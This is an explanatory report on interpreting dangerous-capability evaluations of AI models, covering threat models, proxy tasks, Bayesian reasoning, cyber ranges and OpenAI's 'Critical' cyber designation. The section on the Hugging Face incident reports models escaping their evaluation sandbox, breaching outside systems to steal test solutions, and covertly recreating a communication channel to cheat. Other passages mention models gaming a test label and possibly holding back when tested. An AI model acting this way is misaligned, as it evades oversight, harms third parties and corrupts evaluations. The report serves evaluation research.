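# When a dangerous-capability test result calls for action

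## How a test score becomes a claim about danger

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could lead to severe harm. Developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI run these tests on new models, as do government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and specialist groups such as SecureBio, which works on biological risk. The tests typically examine whether a model can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automate sophisticated cyberattacks, or do AI research on its own, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers. Developers publish the results in system cards, the documents that accompany a model's release, and use the results to help decide what safeguards the model needs and who may have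 access to it.

Almost none of these tests measures the harm itself. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives a clear example: evaluators can't let an amateur try to build a biological weapon with a model's help to see what happens. They instead test something safe and infer the danger from the result. They reason from a threat model to a proxy task, a score, a baseline, a capability threshold and finally a decision, and can go wrong at any step.

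### From a threat to a test question

A threat model describes a path to harm, including who would act, with what resources, what they would do, and which obstacle the AI model would remove. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting evaluation results, gives a hypothetical example. A small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000 tries to make a dangerous pathogen. Their main obstacle is a lack of hands-on laboratory skill. An AI model that gave them PhD-level advice on specialised techniques, in terms they could follow, would remove part of that obstacle.

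An impressive skill becomes a dangerous capability when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm", according to Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Musheno compares the harmful outcome to a gate, and the actor's expertise, money, materials and access to a ladder that already has some of its rungs. A model can add rungs. An explanation of uranium enrichment brings a person who owns no centrifuges little closer to the gate, but it might help a state with a civilian nuclear programme. The same test score can therefore indicate very different levels of danger, depending on who has the model.

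Musheno applies the criterion to biology. In one study, non-experts who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as people with only the internet. A laboratory trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025 found no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage practical work. If what limits novices is practical skill, the protocol study is only indirect evidence about that limit.

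People disagree about how much the need for bench skill constrains an attacker. Luca Righetti, a co-author of STREAM, argued in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (2024) that manual technique often takes months to learn from experienced scientists, which terrorists cannot easily arrange. A reader of the post who had learned to pipette as a high-school intern called this a very thin line of defence and noted that many people with science degrees could get into a basic laboratory. If the reader is right, good advice is most of what a malicious group lacks, and a test of advice matters more than Righetti's argument implies. Evaluators have to take a position on this in the threat model before they write any test questions.

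A proxy task is a safe, measurable task that stands in for the harmful one. In STREAM's example, an invented report, the model reads a short description of a virology experiment and answers laboratory troubleshooting questions about it. The report justifies this choice by citing expert consultants, who often describe troubleshooting as a necessary step that takes highly specific knowledge. The questions leave out pathogens that people have used as weapons. Real evaluations use similar tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a biology model released on 30 October 2026, lists a test named TroubleshootingBench and another on virology troubleshooting.

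*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) defines a proxy as a task that evaluators can run and on which performance correlates with the capability that worries them. The claim that the two correlate usually rests on an expert's opinion. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring the correlation. Researchers would first show that results on the proxy predict results on similar safe tasks, with an out-of-sample R² above, for example, 0.25. At that modest threshold, the proxy could still leave almost three quarters of the variation unexplained in results that were not used to fit the prediction. Researchers would still have to judge whether the prediction extends from the safe tasks to the harmful one.

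### From a score to a decision

The next link is the score, usually the share of questions answered correctly or of attempts that succeed. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI testing, argues that evaluators treat such scores as measurements of capability without defining capability. GPT-Rosalind-6 illustrates the problem. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it has the same weights, the numerical parameters that fix its behaviour, as OpenAI's main model, GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI gave it no further training. The two differ in which requests they will answer and who may use them. Yet on a test of biological-risk knowledge, GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.3%. GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions and GPT-6 Astra 29.2%, which probably accounts for most of the gap.

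OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, to estimate ability that safety training may hide. GPT-Rosalind-6 reached 85.0% on this score. OpenAI's indicative mark for "High" biological capability, one level below "Critical" in its Preparedness Framework, is 80%. The same answers therefore fall short of the mark under one scoring rule and pass it under another. Refusals are only one reason a score can understate ability. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, multiple attempts and training, and a low score after weak elicitation is little evidence that the model lacks the ability.

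A score also needs a baseline, such as the score from guessing, from people with only internet access, from experts, or from an earlier model. Suppose a model gets 60% on multiple-choice troubleshooting questions. That is a good result if guessing yields 25%, but a poor one if working virologists get 90%. The right baseline depends on the claim. The Frontier Model Forum describes expert performance as a natural line for ruling out risk, because if a novice using the model still does well below expert level on the key technical tasks, those tasks are probably still an obstacle. To measure uplift, which is how much better people do with the model than with the resources they already had, the comparison group has to be similar people with those resources and no model.

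The next step is the capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer or regulator says that stronger safeguards are necessary. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the weapons threshold that Anthropic used before it rewrote its policy in February 2026. It was the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. That wording doesn't specify what score on a troubleshooting test would meet the threshold. Google DeepMind's paper describes the same difficulty with a similar threshold: deciding how much help is meaningful and which weapons count takes an enormous amount of threat modelling.

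Because it is so uncertain how much danger a test score indicates, a careful developer acts early. Evaluators keep a margin of safety, which is the gap between the score that triggers action and the score they think is dangerous. Google DeepMind describes developers who set this gap in computing power or in months, so that they have time to prepare safeguards before a model reaches the threshold. A developer can also use precautionary activation, which means applying a threshold's safeguards because it cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, even though nobody has shown that it has. Some developers commit to such responses in advance.

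OpenAI kept the "High" classification for GPT-Rosalind-6. The model exceeded OpenAI's marks on three of four evaluations when refusals were counted as correct. OpenAI offers the model only to organisations it has approved. It cautions that the tests measure specific capabilities and do not fully examine the ability to cause biological harm.

### Five kinds of finding

Evaluation results support conclusions of quite different strength, even when they all arrive as percentages.

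| Finding | What it licenses one to conclude |
|---|---|
| Rule-in result | With high confidence, the capability is present at a concerning level. |
| Rule-out result, or reassuring null | With high confidence, the capability is absent at a concerning level. |
| Inconclusive result | Neither presence nor absence; the evidence fits both. |
| Relative uplift from a low base | The model multiplies people's chances, which may still be small. |
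| Comparative ranking | One model does better than another on this test; how near either is to a threshold remains unknown. |

Relative uplift is uplift stated as a ratio, so it doesn't show how often people succeed. Suppose one novice in a hundred completes a laboratory task with the internet and four in a hundred complete it with a model. The relative uplift is fourfold, but the absolute success rate with the model, meaning the share of attempts that succeed, is 4%. Whether this calls for action depends on the smallest effect that would change the decision, called the smallest effect of interest. Evaluators should set it before they run the test. The three-point increase here would meet a threshold of two percentage points, provided the study was large enough to establish it, but not a threshold of ten.

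Rankings are common because they take little effort to produce. In December 2026, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) described OpenAI's newest flagship as highly capable on its biology benchmarks, with mixed changes relative to earlier models and no distinct step change. That is a reason to handle GPT-6.2 Astra much as OpenAI handled its predecessors, but it is not evidence that the predecessors were safe. The Frontier Model Forum accepts a ranking as grounds for calling a model's risk acceptable in two situations: the new model is weaker than one that a developer has already judged safe without safeguards, or it is about as strong as one that particular safeguards made safe and the developer will apply similar safeguards again. In both situations, the conclusion depends on how the older model was tested.

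Developers would most like to have rule-out results, but there is reason to use the term sparingly. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests are generally not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. Still, a model's failure on a test can make it much less likely that the model has the capability, without excluding it. How much less likely depends on the difficulty of the test.

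### Why easy and hard tests point in opposite directions

Righetti's post follows an imaginary chief executive who wants to know whether a new model could teach a layperson to make a biological weapon. The model does well on a hard knowledge test, but knowing facts about viruses is far from being able to make one, so the question remains largely open. The company next turns to protocol troubleshooting. The start-up FutureHouse had run such a test and found that the models of the time did much worse than PhD researchers, which reassures the chief executive. A year later, a new model passes the troubleshooting test. It may now be dangerous, but a layperson might not know what to ask it, or might lack the practical skill to act on a correct answer.

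Righetti calls this one-directional. Troubleshooting on paper is easier than guiding a novice through months of real work, so a model that fails the paper version almost certainly cannot do the rest. A pass proves little, because many models that can troubleshoot on paper still cannot guide the real work. A pass on a very hard test is informative because hardly any model without the capability would pass, though a model could fail and still be able to give dangerous help.

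Bayes' rule shows how large the difference is. The rule gives the probability that a model is capable once the result is in:

P(capable | pass) = P(pass | capable) × P(capable) ÷ P(pass)

Here P(capable) is the prior, the probability before the test that a model has the dangerous capability, and P(pass) is the share of all models, capable or incapable, that would pass. If the prior is 20%, then 200 of every 1,000 models are capable and 800 are not. Suppose 95% of the capable models and 50% of the incapable ones pass an easy test. Then 190 capable and 400 incapable models pass, so a model that passes has a probability of 190/590, or about 32%, of being capable. The other 10 capable and 400 incapable models fail, so a model that fails has a probability of about 2% of being capable. Now suppose 40% of the capable models and 1% of the incapable ones pass a hard test. Then 80 capable and 8 incapable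 models pass, and 120 capable and 792 incapable models fail. The probability of being capable is about 91% for a model that passes and about 13% for one that fails.

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Capable models that pass | 95% | 40% |
| Incapable models that pass | 50% | 1% |
| Probability of capability after a pass | about 32% | about 91% |
| Probability of capability after a fail | about 2% | about 13% |

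These numbers are illustrative. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), which models such testing mathematically, says that inferring the sensitivity of real evaluations, meaning how reliably they catch a capability that is there, is challenging. Nobody can give a trustworthy figure such as 91% in an actual system card. The arithmetic is useful for finding which assumption affects the result most.

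The conclusion from a pass on the hard test depends most on the assumption that only 1% of incapable models pass. If the answers had leaked into the training data and 10% of incapable models could pass, the probability of danger after a pass would drop from 91% to 50%. The conclusion from a fail on the easy test depends most on the assumption that only 5% of capable models fail. If careless elicitation raised that share to 30%, the probability of danger after a fail would be 13% instead of 2%, and the result would be about as reassuring to the company as a fail on the hard test.

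The prior matters as well. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) makes this point about software that detects AI-written essays. Even if a detector flags 95% of AI-written essays, the chance that a flagged essay came from an AI also depends on how common such essays are in the class. Dangerous capabilities become more common as models improve. If the probability that a model has the capability is 50% before the same easy test, a fail lowers it to about 9%. So a troubleshooting test that gave good reassurance about one generation of models will give less about the next, even if the new model also fails.

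Eventually the new model passes the easy test. A test is saturated when models score so high that it can no longer provide reassurance or distinguish between them. Righetti worried that developers would reach this point without a harder test ready. For the novice threat model, he sketched a possible harder test, a randomised trial in which non-experts try to produce a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half with an AI mentor and half with only the internet. Each would get $50,000, access to a secure laboratory fitted out like a garage, and perhaps three months. One reader asked what would follow if both groups did well. Another answered that this would be bad news, but that safeguards on the model would do little about it, since people would succeed without the model. So a hard test also needs a baseline. Righetti left open whether a success rate of 5% would justify drastic measures,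 or only 50%.

Cybersecurity already has a test nearer the hard end. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted route of attack, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra, tested without the guardrails of the public version, succeeded in all 12 attempts. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Astra's successes are strong evidence that it can break into networks of this kind. Sol's failures are weaker evidence about its abilities, since it might get through a less demanding network. AISI stressed that its results show minimum capabilities, not upper limits. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) also describes every success as a lower bound, and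 adds that it is often unclear how far an ability shown in one setting carries over to another.

Righetti's argument is in some tension with that of Clymer and colleagues (2024), who write in *Safety Cases* that developers can easily provide evidence of a dangerous capability by showing that a model succeeds at an array of proxy tasks. They set a higher standard for claiming that a capability is absent, requiring that the claim still hold after attempts to train the model for those tasks. The two positions are compatible once we account for how difficult the proxy tasks are. Success on tasks as demanding as the harmful work is convincing evidence of the capability, but success on multiple-choice questions about a failed experiment is much weaker evidence.

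### Saying beforehand what a score would mean

Readers of a system card can seldom tell from a percentage alone which sort of test produced it. STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies, has a criterion that addresses this problem. At a minimum, a developer must state whether a score on the test could count as strong evidence that the model has, or lacks, the capability of concern. For full credit, the developer must give the score ranges that would rule the capability in or out, briefly justify them, and disclose whether the evaluators chose them before or after running the test.

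The criterion comes with an invented example that uses the troubleshooting questions. In it, evaluators register in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against expert-level troubleshooting ability. They choose 60% because human novices, undergraduates in science and engineering, get that score. Multiple-choice questions are also likely to be much easier than helping with real laboratory work, so a model that does worse than the novices would clearly lack the capability. A score of 60% or more would be minor evidence that the capability is present and would call for further testing. The evaluators also caution that about 30% of the questions cover a narrow set of techniques that most misuse would probably not involve.

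This test is easy, and its published score ranges explain what the results mean. It can yield a rule-out result, but even a score of 100% would not yield a rule-in result. A developer who ran only tests of this type could never find the capability present, and an outsider would notice this from the published ranges. The cut-off is cruder than it looks, however. On a test of 48 questions, 28 correct answers make 58% and 29 make 60%, so one lucky guess can change the result from strong evidence of absence to a call for more testing. STREAM also covers only the reporting. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could satisfy the standard with a badly flawed evaluation, as long as readers have enough information to see the flaws.

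At the end of 2026, developers only partly explain how test scores relate to their capability thresholds. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) sorts its biology evaluations into those that assess "High" capability, those that assess "Critical" capability, and additional ones for information, so readers can see which threshold a test concerns. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's second biology threshold, but objected that nobody outside could tell what higher score would have triggered it. In one exercise, expert teams worked with the model on biological design problems, and graders scored their reports for feasibility. No report has so far scored above 3 out of 10. Without a stated trigger, readers cannot know whether a score of 4 would have changed Anthropic's decision or whether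 it would have taken an 8.

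## What shows that a threshold has been crossed

A rule-in result requires more than a high score. The task must be close to the harmful act, and the model must complete all of it repeatedly, under conditions that match the threat model. The score must also reach a level that the evaluators set before they saw the results.

How closely a test resembles real use matters because a test score mainly predicts performance on similar test items. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* explains that a model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions correctly will probably do about as well on other questions from that set. Real attacks do not come from that set, so the score is weaker evidence of how the model would perform in them. The UK Government ran weekly hackathons in which teams used frontier models to search its public code for unknown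 flaws, because a high benchmark score in an artificial environment may not carry over to a real one.

A model must also complete the whole task, because some of the required skills are often useless without the rest. According to *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by the security company Irregular, an attacker can usually carry out an attack through several different combinations of capabilities, and a model is dangerous if it has every capability in at least one of them. For example, a model that can only write convincing phishing emails doesn't pose the threat of an AI agent that attacks large corporate networks by itself. If the model also has even basic knowledge of how to proceed once inside a network, the threat is much greater.

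Repetition guards against flukes and gives an estimate of how often the model succeeds. Even a low success rate can matter if an attacker can keep trying. The test conditions include the model's tools and access, how much human help it gets and what defences it faces. For scoring, Irregular suggests choosing a success rate in advance, such as 10%, and then finding the hardest tasks at which the model still achieves it. Evaluators who choose the rate after the test can pick one that gives almost any result they want.

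### A simulated attack on a company network

AISI's cyber test The Last Ones meets several of these conditions. AISI's older cyber tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. No model could complete any of these before April 2025. But each challenge tests only particular skills, and a real attack involves dozens of linked steps. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack, from the first survey to a complete takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to carry out the attack.

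Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to do so. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The three complete runs account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, so its seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps, little more than Opus 4.6 usually completed. The complete runs are therefore a more important difference between the two models than the gap in their averages.

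Those three runs are unlikely to be luck. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that got each step right 90% of the time would finish only about 3% of its attempts. To finish 30%, it would need to get each step right about 96% of the time. Real steps vary in difficulty and depend on earlier ones, so these figures only illustrate how reliable a model must be to complete a run.

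AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May 2026 that a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The newer checkpoint also finished 3 of 10 attempts at a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes the kind of technology that runs industrial equipment. The April version had failed Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

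Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer checkpoint is better at The Last Ones. If the two versions were equally good, a gap of three or more successes would appear in about a quarter of such comparisons. There is better evidence that each version can do the task at a meaningful rate. Irregular uses a pass mark of 10% as an example. A model with a true success rate of exactly 10% would finish at least 3 of 10 attempts about 7% of the time, but at least 6 of 10 only about once in 7,000 times. With that pass mark, the April result would have been suggestive and the May result decisive. AISI did not publish a pass mark with either result.

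The range does not match real conditions well. The model started with access to the network and explicit instructions to attack it. Nobody was defending the network, it had no defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. The range's designers had also arranged the vulnerabilities into a sequence that led to the goal. AISI's ranges still lacked active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for alerts when it described them again in July 2026. However, the limited computing budget may have held the model back. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes, so an attacker who could pay for more might do better.

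AISI wrote that the model was at least capable of attacking "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own, once someone had gained access to the network. AISI could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems. This is close to a rule-in result for a threat model in which a criminal already has a way into a small firm with poor security, but it leaves open whether the model could attack a bank with a security team watching its network.

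Whether the same test runs show that a threshold has been crossed can therefore depend on how the threshold is worded. A model can meet OpenAI's "High" cyber level by helping meaningfully with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. Three takeovers of a network that has no alarms are good evidence that a model can plan and persist, but almost no evidence that it can act stealthily.

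### How GPT-6 Astra became "Critical"

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6 Astra concerned a higher level, "Critical". Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches this level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Hardened systems have strong protections against attack.

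On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It cited internal evaluations from the previous few days and expert judgement, but published no scores. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, a case of precautionary activation. By 18 August its wording was slightly stronger, and *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "preliminary evidence" that Astra may meet the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI stated in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra did meet it.

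OpenAI attributed the change to more evidence and additional evaluations. It described a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, and results on a new version with 20 recently disclosed flaws. It also described attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It did not say which of these results it already had on 7 August. The new version covers flaws disclosed between June and August, so OpenAI probably finished it after that date. Outsiders still can't tell how much of the change came from new tests and how much from a closer look at old ones.

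OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, gave more detail. The attacks on the browser and the operating system are the evidence closest to the definition of Critical. Human experts supervised Astra for safety in these tests and checked its results, but they were not allowed to give it ideas or steer its research. Astra started with a goal, the target's source code and common research tools, and could use up to 64 subordinate agents. It took control of a browser after 29 hours. The experts then determined that this build lacked some of the protections in the official release, and they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release. It succeeded after another 12 hours. In the other test, Astra started from an ordinary user's account and took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

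These were real, widely used products, and Astra completed the attacks. The evidence on repetition is weaker, because OpenAI did not report the number of attempts on each target. The same system card sets a numerical pass mark for each biology test, such as 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. But for cybersecurity it contains only the verbal definition, and OpenAI has not published how many systems count as "many".

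The other tests show a large advance on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had placed at High.

| Test | What the model had to attack or analyse | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox Bench | 22 targets modelled on OpenAI's internal systems | 10 solved | 1 solved |
| SRE-Bench | 262 programs without their source code, four attempts each | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| FrontierCyber, all levels | 226 challenges on real software and hardware | 86 solved | 34 solved |
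| FrontierCyber, "Elite" level | 7 challenges | 0 solved | 0 solved |
| CyScenarioBench | 10 long attack scenarios | 59% average success | 27% average success |

Irregular, which ran FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench for OpenAI, reached a conclusion that is in tension with the designation. It judged that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the capabilities it saw "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Irregular saw Astra break into part of a common browser with one of its main protections switched off, whereas OpenAI saw Astra defeat an official browser release. The two organisations may have chosen different targets, allowed different amounts of effort or meant different things by "hardened". Outsiders can't tell which, because OpenAI withheld the product names and detailed configurations.

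OpenAI had good reason to withhold them, because some systems may still have the flaws. Without them, readers can see what Astra achieved and how closely experts supervised it, but cannot repeat the most important tests. The published evidence strongly supports the claim that Astra can break into some hardened systems without expert guidance, but the claim that it can break into "many" of them depends more on OpenAI's judgement.

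FrontierCyber also shows why it matters to fix a pass mark in advance. Irregular sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty. Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium and 39% of the Hard, while Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. With a pass mark of 10%, the two models have the same capability level, since both pass at Hard and fail at Elite. With a pass mark of 25%, Astra still passes at Hard, but Sol fails even at Easy. Both models also did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the predicted difficulties were unreliable.

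### How a high score can be wrong

Some high scores are false positives, meaning the model passes without having the capability the evaluators wanted to measure. Answers may have leaked into its training data, the model may have cheated, or the grading may have been too lenient.

OpenAI suspected that a leak was behind Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which uses publicly known flaws. In one task, Astra could not exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different known flaw and succeeded with that one. This success is weak evidence that Astra can work out an attack for itself. It is better evidence of the danger to people who haven't updated their software, because an attacker can use an attack whether the model remembers it or invents it. Whether a score is a false positive can therefore depend on the threat model.

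The fresh version of the test addressed the problem by using only flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. OpenAI reports that Astra succeeded far more often than Sol on this version and, in the process, found and used two previously unknown flaws, which it could not have memorised.

A model cheats on the scorer when it earns points without doing the task. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, models had to choose which of five candidate proteins bind to a target, without being told how many do. Some interim versions of Astra worked out that only one did, because a label in the test's software contained "single_true". The hint didn't help the finished Astra, which scored 0%, but it would have made a high score hard to trust, and this is partly why OpenAI is retiring the test. In ExploitGym, models have to turn known flaws into working attacks. To guard against such shortcuts, the current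 version keeps the model offline and requires an AI judge to confirm that a successful attack used the intended flaw.

Graders can also be wrong. OpenAI found that the public grader for another test, SEC-bench Pro, could not accurately determine whether a model had found the flaw in question, so it added a second AI agent to examine how the model reached its answer. The people who run a benchmark may miss such errors if they look only at final scores.

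ExploitBench's scoring is deliberately lenient. It combines a model's progress over five attempts at each flaw and gives full credit if any attempt succeeds completely. A model that succeeded in half of its attempts at every flaw would still score about 97% or more, so Astra's perfect score does not mean that it succeeded every time. This scoring is a reasonable way to measure what an attacker who can retry might achieve, but it does not measure reliability.

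OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers, which can also push a model over a mark. On a 60-question biology test, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, past the 80% mark. The higher score could not support a rule-in result, because it includes 16 questions that Astra refused to answer. OpenAI itself describes its High classification for biology as precautionary.

### The look-up-table objection

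Even on a perfectly clean test, a positive result proves only that the model can handle the tested items. Any broader conclusion requires an assumption about how the model produced its answers. A program that only looked up responses in a table of correct answers to the test questions would get a perfect score and be useless on any other question. An evaluator who saw only the questions and answers could not distinguish it from a capable model.

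The objection is logically sound. Nobody thinks that a frontier model is literally such a table, but according to the objection, evaluators should include that belief among their stated assumptions. The objection also matters in practice wherever a model may have seen the answers. Even the 32-step network could be defeated by a program replaying a recording of one successful attack, if the network responded the same way every time.

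The objection weakens when the tasks are new and varied, because a table can only contain answers that someone or something has already produced. When Astra broke into the official release of a browser through flaws unknown to its maintainers, there was no published answer to store. A critic could still suppose that the model had memorised an unpublished attack, but would have to suppose the same for the operating system, the database and the mobile phone in which Astra also found unknown flaws. Each further success on a different kind of target makes that explanation less plausible. Fifty more questions from the same benchmark would weaken it less, since a single leak could account for all the correct answers.

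Showing that a model has a capability also takes less evidence than showing that it lacks one. To show that a model can break into some hardened browser, evaluators need one verified success. To show that it cannot, they would have to rule out success with every prompt, tool, budget and form of extra training that an attacker might use. They would also have to assume that the model was not recognising the test and holding back. A success therefore sets a lower bound on ability, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* argues, but failures do not establish an upper bound.

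The asymmetry covers only what the model has done. Defeating one hardened browser proves that Astra can defeat at least one. Concluding that it can defeat "many hardened systems" requires the tested systems to be typical. If OpenAI's experts happened to choose two unusually weak products, that conclusion could be false even though the successes were genuine.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI obtained evidence of its models' capabilities that no evaluator had planned to collect. During internal cyber evaluations, the models escaped the environment meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The models had been working on ExploitGym and tried to get its solutions. OpenAI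 called the incident unprecedented and said it was sharing early findings partly to help others judge "what models are now capable of", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

In some ways, the incident is stronger evidence of capability than a planned test would be. The target was a working company, so no test designer could have made it artificially easy. The models completed the break-in without instructions to attack Hugging Face, and they could not have done it with a look-up table of test answers. Any ExploitGym score they obtained with stolen solutions would have been a false positive, but the theft was better evidence of cyber ability than an honest score on many of the tasks would have been.

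It is harder to tell from the incident which capability threshold a model has crossed. Several models took part, including GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI attributes the attack mainly to a research model of similar scale. OpenAI (2026) describes that model as an internal prototype that it never intended to release and has since deactivated. The company had reduced the models' safeguards for the evaluation, so a criminal with an ordinary account would have faced different conditions. It later concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. There is also no success rate, because nobody designed the event as a series of attempts. Astra was not involved, so the incident is not evidence about its abilities in particular. OpenAI still described Sol as High in August.

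The evidence firmly supports a narrower conclusion, which is that by July 2026 OpenAI had models that, with reduced safeguards, could compromise a real technology company without a person directing them to do so. Whatever this implies about members of the public, it is a rule-in result for a developer deciding how to isolate its next evaluation, because it shows that the capability is present.

The incident also showed that such evidence can arrive before a formal finding, so a developer that waits for a scheduled evaluation can miss a capability its models are already using. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. According to a timeline cited in Musheno's explainer for CSIS, the Washington think tank, models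 in training had used shared infrastructure to coordinate and cheat on tasks that were accidentally impossible. OpenAI discovered this after the coordination caused an outage, fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training. Within days the models had recreated their communication channel, which they later used in the attack.

A model may be able to do something dangerous and still not do it, so the absence of unplanned behaviour is much less informative than its presence. After the incident, OpenAI built simulated tests that gave models an opportunity to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving a very hard task. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack it in 56% of the tests, and OpenAI reports that Astra never tried. This is encouraging evidence about Astra's behaviour, but it doesn't show that Astra is incapable of such attacks. When OpenAI later instructed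 Astra to attack the simulated infrastructure, to study whether monitors would notice, some of its attacks succeeded.

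## When failure on a test is reassuring

Evaluators learn more about inability from a model that tries a dangerous task and fails than from one that never tries. But a few failures prove little, because a model that succeeds in 5% of its attempts will fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time. A rule-out result, or reassuring null, must therefore put an upper bound on the success rate that is below the level of concern.

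A finding of "no significant difference" does not meet this standard. An ordinary significance test assumes that the model makes no difference and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. A small study will rarely contradict it, even when it is false. Bilinski and Hatfield (2018), in *Seeking evidence of absence*, describe the same mistake among researchers who check the assumptions behind their statistical models, fail to find a violation, and conclude that there is none.

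Suppose 5 of 50 novices complete a task with the internet alone and 8 of 50 complete it with an AI model. The difference is not significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 percentage points in favour of the internet to 19 in favour of the model. If the smallest effect that would be a safety concern is 10 points, the study has not ruled it out. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends equivalence tests, which reverse the burden of proof by requiring researchers to show that the effect lies within limits they set in advance. The paper also recommends 95% power for the smallest effect of concern, which means a 95% chance of detecting that effect if it exists.

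Such certainty requires a large study. If the true success rate is 10% in both groups, researchers need about 195 people in each group for a 95% chance of ruling out a 10-percentage-point benefit from the model. Bilinski and Hatfield likewise found that equivalence tests have low power to rule out many violations large enough to matter.

### How many failures are enough

The calculation is simpler when evaluators want to know only how often one model succeeds. If the success rate is p, each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which n straight failures would happen exactly 5% of the time:

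(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

At any higher rate, an unbroken run of failures would be rarer still, so the data exclude those rates at the 95% level.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate not excluded |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For larger tests the bound is close to 3 divided by n, a shortcut called the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces it to a 1983 medical statistics paper. The bound means that a model whose true rate is exactly at the bound would have zero occurrences in n trials only 5% of the time, not that there is a 95% probability that the true rate is lower.

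Kaur, who works for a security company, studies tests of whether models give harmful answers, but the same arithmetic applies to capability tests. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to them, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%. This result is good evidence against a rate of 1%, but only weak evidence against a rate of 0.1%, because a model with that rate would still give no harmful answers 59% of the time.

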